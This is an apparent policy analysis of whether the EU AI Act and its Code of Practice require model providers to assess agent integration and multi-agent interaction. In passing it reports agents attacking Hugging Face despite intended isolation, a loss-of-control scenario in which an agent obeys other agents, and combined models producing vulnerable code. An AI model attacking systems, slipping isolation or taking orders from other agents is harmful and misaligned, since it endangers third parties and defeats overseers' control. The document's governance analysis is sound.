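The rule for integration works well, although the Code uses different tests for different tasks. In the recruitment example, the developer doesn't have to document a mailbox it doesn't know about, but it should consider that there might be one when it assesses the risk of cyberattacks.

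For the four risks that every signatory must assess, interaction becomes relevant when the signatory writes scenarios for how the harm could occur. For example, a loss-of-control scenario could involve an agent that accepts orders from other agents. The Code treats these scenarios as part of identifying risks, so a signatory can't ignore interaction just because the four risks are already on its list.

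When a provider arranges contact between its model and other agents, the firmer rule for integration applies. For example, if the provider sells a product in which its model delegates work to other agents, those agents are part of the expected context of use, and the provider has to test the model in an equivalent setup. The weaker rule applies mainly to contact with agents outside the product.

The Code's testing standards set some limits even for outside contact. Signatories must ensure the "external validity" of their full evaluations, meaning the results are a good enough proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a signatory could show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. If customers' agents regularly negotiate with other companies' agents but the provider tests its model alone, that is an obvious difference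 to document.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In a later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, and two offices are a small sample, but an assessment based only on the first office would have been misleading about how the system would perform in the second.

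The Hugging Face incident also changes how the rule works in practice, because signatories must consider serious incidents, including those involving similar models, when they list risks. A provider of highly capable agents would now find it hard to argue that contact among copies of its model can't contribute to cyberattacks or loss of control. The evidence is weaker for contact with other companies' agents, so the provider could more easily dispute that risk.

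### Where capabilities still come first

Measure 4.1 is the main reason to doubt that deployment matters much in the end. Signatories use tiers based on capabilities to judge whether each of the four mandatory risks is acceptable, and adding propensities, risk estimates or other metrics is optional.

Suppose a provider's tier for cyberattacks is reached when a model completes a difficult attack in at least half of its attempts. The provider's own model succeeds in only 2% of attempts. A user who ran 50 independent copies would have about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. That chance could be higher if the copies shared what they learned, or lower if they interfered with each other. The measured capability of a single copy is the same in all these cases.

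Other parts of the Code reduce this problem. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must consider at least the information it gathered while identifying and analysing the risk. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for changes and uncertainties in the *sources* of the risk, which include access to computing power and interaction with other AI systems. A provider that knows its users can cheaply run 50 copies should therefore leave a wider margin. Better still, it could define the tier by what an attacker can achieve with a realistic budget.

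But the Code does not set the size of the margin. A provider could carefully assess how people will deploy its model and then release it mainly because no single copy has reached the tier on its own. The AI Office could question the provider's justification, but it would be disputing a judgement rather than identifying a clear breach. Providers must still assess deployment, but Measure 4.1 limits how much that assessment affects release decisions.

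The Guidelines also prioritize capabilities. The European Commission lets providers contest classification by arguing about capabilities (paragraph 34), so a provider could infer that tools and users are irrelevant to systemic risk in general.

That inference goes too far, because paragraph 34 is about which models have systemic risk, while Article 55 is about what their providers must then do. Even for classification, the European Commission strongly advises providers to include other information that may bear on capabilities, such as "expected tool use".

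Paragraph 34 does affect Article 55, because the same definition of systemic risk applies there. As with sycophancy, a provider could try to exclude a harm that much weaker models can also cause. Nugteren cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes. Those programs were far less capable than today's leading models. An equivalent crash caused by simple AI agents might not meet the Act's definition, even if it were a disaster for the market.

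An experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Nugteren also cites, fits the definition better. The researchers got vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they combined Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, compared with under 3% with either model alone. Their study concerned an attacker who deliberately uses several models, so it provides little evidence about agents that meet by chance. But if an attack depends on the skill of the stronger model, its provider can't easily dismiss the risk as unrelated to advanced capabilities.

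### What follows for a provider that has not signed

The Code can't create a duty that the Act doesn't contain. The Commission found the Code an adequate way to show compliance, but that doesn't make every measure in it necessary. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, may therefore show compliance by other methods. Samwald and colleagues also state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

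It still has to show that those methods satisfy Article 55. The European Commission expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its model. The Commission may also treat the commitments a signatory has implemented as a reason to reduce its fine.

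Suppose a company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice sells access to a model that can run code. Instead of building a test for each common tool, it could first release the model to a small group of customers and study how they use it. This might be an adequate alternative if the group is small enough and the safeguards are strong enough to prevent systemic harm during the trial. Testing only the bare model would be much harder to defend, because Article 55 itself covers risks from use.

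The company could argue that it has no interaction to assess because its agents have no contact with other agents. It would need evidence that the isolation works, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If contact is part of the product, the company would need some way to study it, though not necessarily one from the Code.

The duty to report serious incidents also applies to providers that haven't signed the Code. In its Guidelines, the European Commission explains that the AI Office counts serious cyberattacks related to a model as serious incidents. A non-signatory therefore can't ignore attacks by its agents on the grounds that only the Code lists cybersecurity breaches, although a court might still prefer the Act's narrower wording.

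To fine a non-signatory for ignoring an integration, the Commission would have to base its case on Article 55 and show that the integration could have been a source of a systemic risk and that the company's alternative method was inadequate. This is harder than comparing a signatory's conduct with a specific measure. The task could become easier if the Commission used its power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" within the Union, but the Guidelines don't explain what that would mean for companies that have not signed.

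### Who thinks a duty exists

The European Commission's current view supports some duty to assess integration and interaction. In its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says that the duties of providers of models with systemic risk include considering a model's "agentic use". It cites, among other provisions, the entry on interactions in Appendix 1.3, the rule on matching the expected context of use, and the techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. An earlier version of the answer from the AI Act Service Desk contained the same passage, so the Commission kept its view while it updated the dates for other rules.

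But the answer does not settle how much a provider must do. The Commission refers only to "considerations" about agentic use, and its thinking on agents is still preliminary. It also puts an optional technique next to a firm rule on testing without distinguishing them. The answer is good evidence that the Commission considers interaction relevant, but weak evidence that it would punish a provider for not testing it.

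The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has argued for strong duties on model providers. In a talk on its 2025 report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, it said that companies along the whole value chain have responsibilities, but that model providers bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. A provider could reply that the company that builds an agent knows more about its tools and customers. Both points are sound, because the provider is better placed to find weaknesses in the model, while the company building the agent is better placed to see how they affect its product.

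Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), of The Future Society, are less certain about what the current rules require. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they ask the AI Office to clarify what providers must do about "foreseeable" integration and how they should handle risks that arise only from interaction between agents, when no single output is harmful. In their view, the Code acknowledges these risks but leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for them.

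Their criticism is right about method, because the Code names a few techniques without explaining when a provider needs them, how many agents it should test together or which result would be unacceptable. But the criticism goes too far on responsibility. A signatory that identifies a systemic risk has to assess and mitigate it, and the Code makes no exception for risks that arise from several harmless-looking outputs. It is still unclear how responsibility is shared when the other agents belong to another company.

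Gardhouse and Oueslati, in their longer article with Kolt, trace the problem to the Act's basic design. They argue that legislators tacitly assumed that developers can draw a clear boundary around a model or system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a well-defined role. Agents that adapt and act on their own challenge all three assumptions. Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around separate models or systems to miss many risks that appear only in real use.

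Article 55 and the Code do require providers to monitor a model after its release, report incidents and update their assessments. But these duties cover only models with systemic risk, and they depend on information that other companies may not share. The criticism is therefore stronger for ordinary agents and for interactions between different companies' products than for a leading developer's own chatbot.

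The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, found potential gaps in the EU's rules for agents and recommended more continuous and dynamic oversight, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). A similar reply applies here, since providers of models with systemic risk already have to assess them continuously. Continuous oversight by a regulator would be a larger change, because the AI Office mostly relies on reports and requests for information.

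Nugteren makes the most specific proposal for closing the gap. She argues that tests of one model's tendencies can't detect effects that exist only when models interact, and recommends that the Commission require interaction tests where multi-agent deployment is foreseeable. She proposes this as a new requirement, which suggests that she doesn't consider the present duty clear enough.

No provider can test its model with every possible partner, and finding the cause of a failure is also hard. In a study that Nugteren cites, leading AI models identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. She proposes that providers study typical situations rather than every possible combination. These include competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and work with systems that have other goals. Model providers would document what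 they know about interaction and disclose what they had not tested, while the companies that build and use agents would do most of the testing in their own settings.

Her division of labour is practical, but under the current law model providers could leave the testing to companies that don't have to do it. A company that builds an agent outside the high-risk categories has no general duty under the Act to assess the agent's risks, as the office-supplies agent in the recruitment example showed. Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider adding sufficiently autonomous agents to those categories.

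Companies have objected that the Code is too demanding. When Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection was general, but it could apply to the rules on deployment, since Article 55 of the Act does not mention scaffolding, customers' products or contact between agents.

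Article 55 does mention use and sources, so a provider can't treat everything outside the model as the drafters' invention. Some details do go beyond the text. For example, nothing in Article 55 expressly requires a provider to consider how people use *similar* models when it designs its tests. Signatories accepted these details voluntarily, so the additions are no hardship for them.

Companies that have not signed the Code have a better complaint about the gap analysis. If the Commission asks them to explain every departure from the Code, formally voluntary measures become the standard it judges them by. The Commission can reasonably ask for the comparison, because it needs a way to check an unfamiliar method. But it should accept a different method that addresses the same systemic risk, even if the company has skipped a test that every signatory runs.
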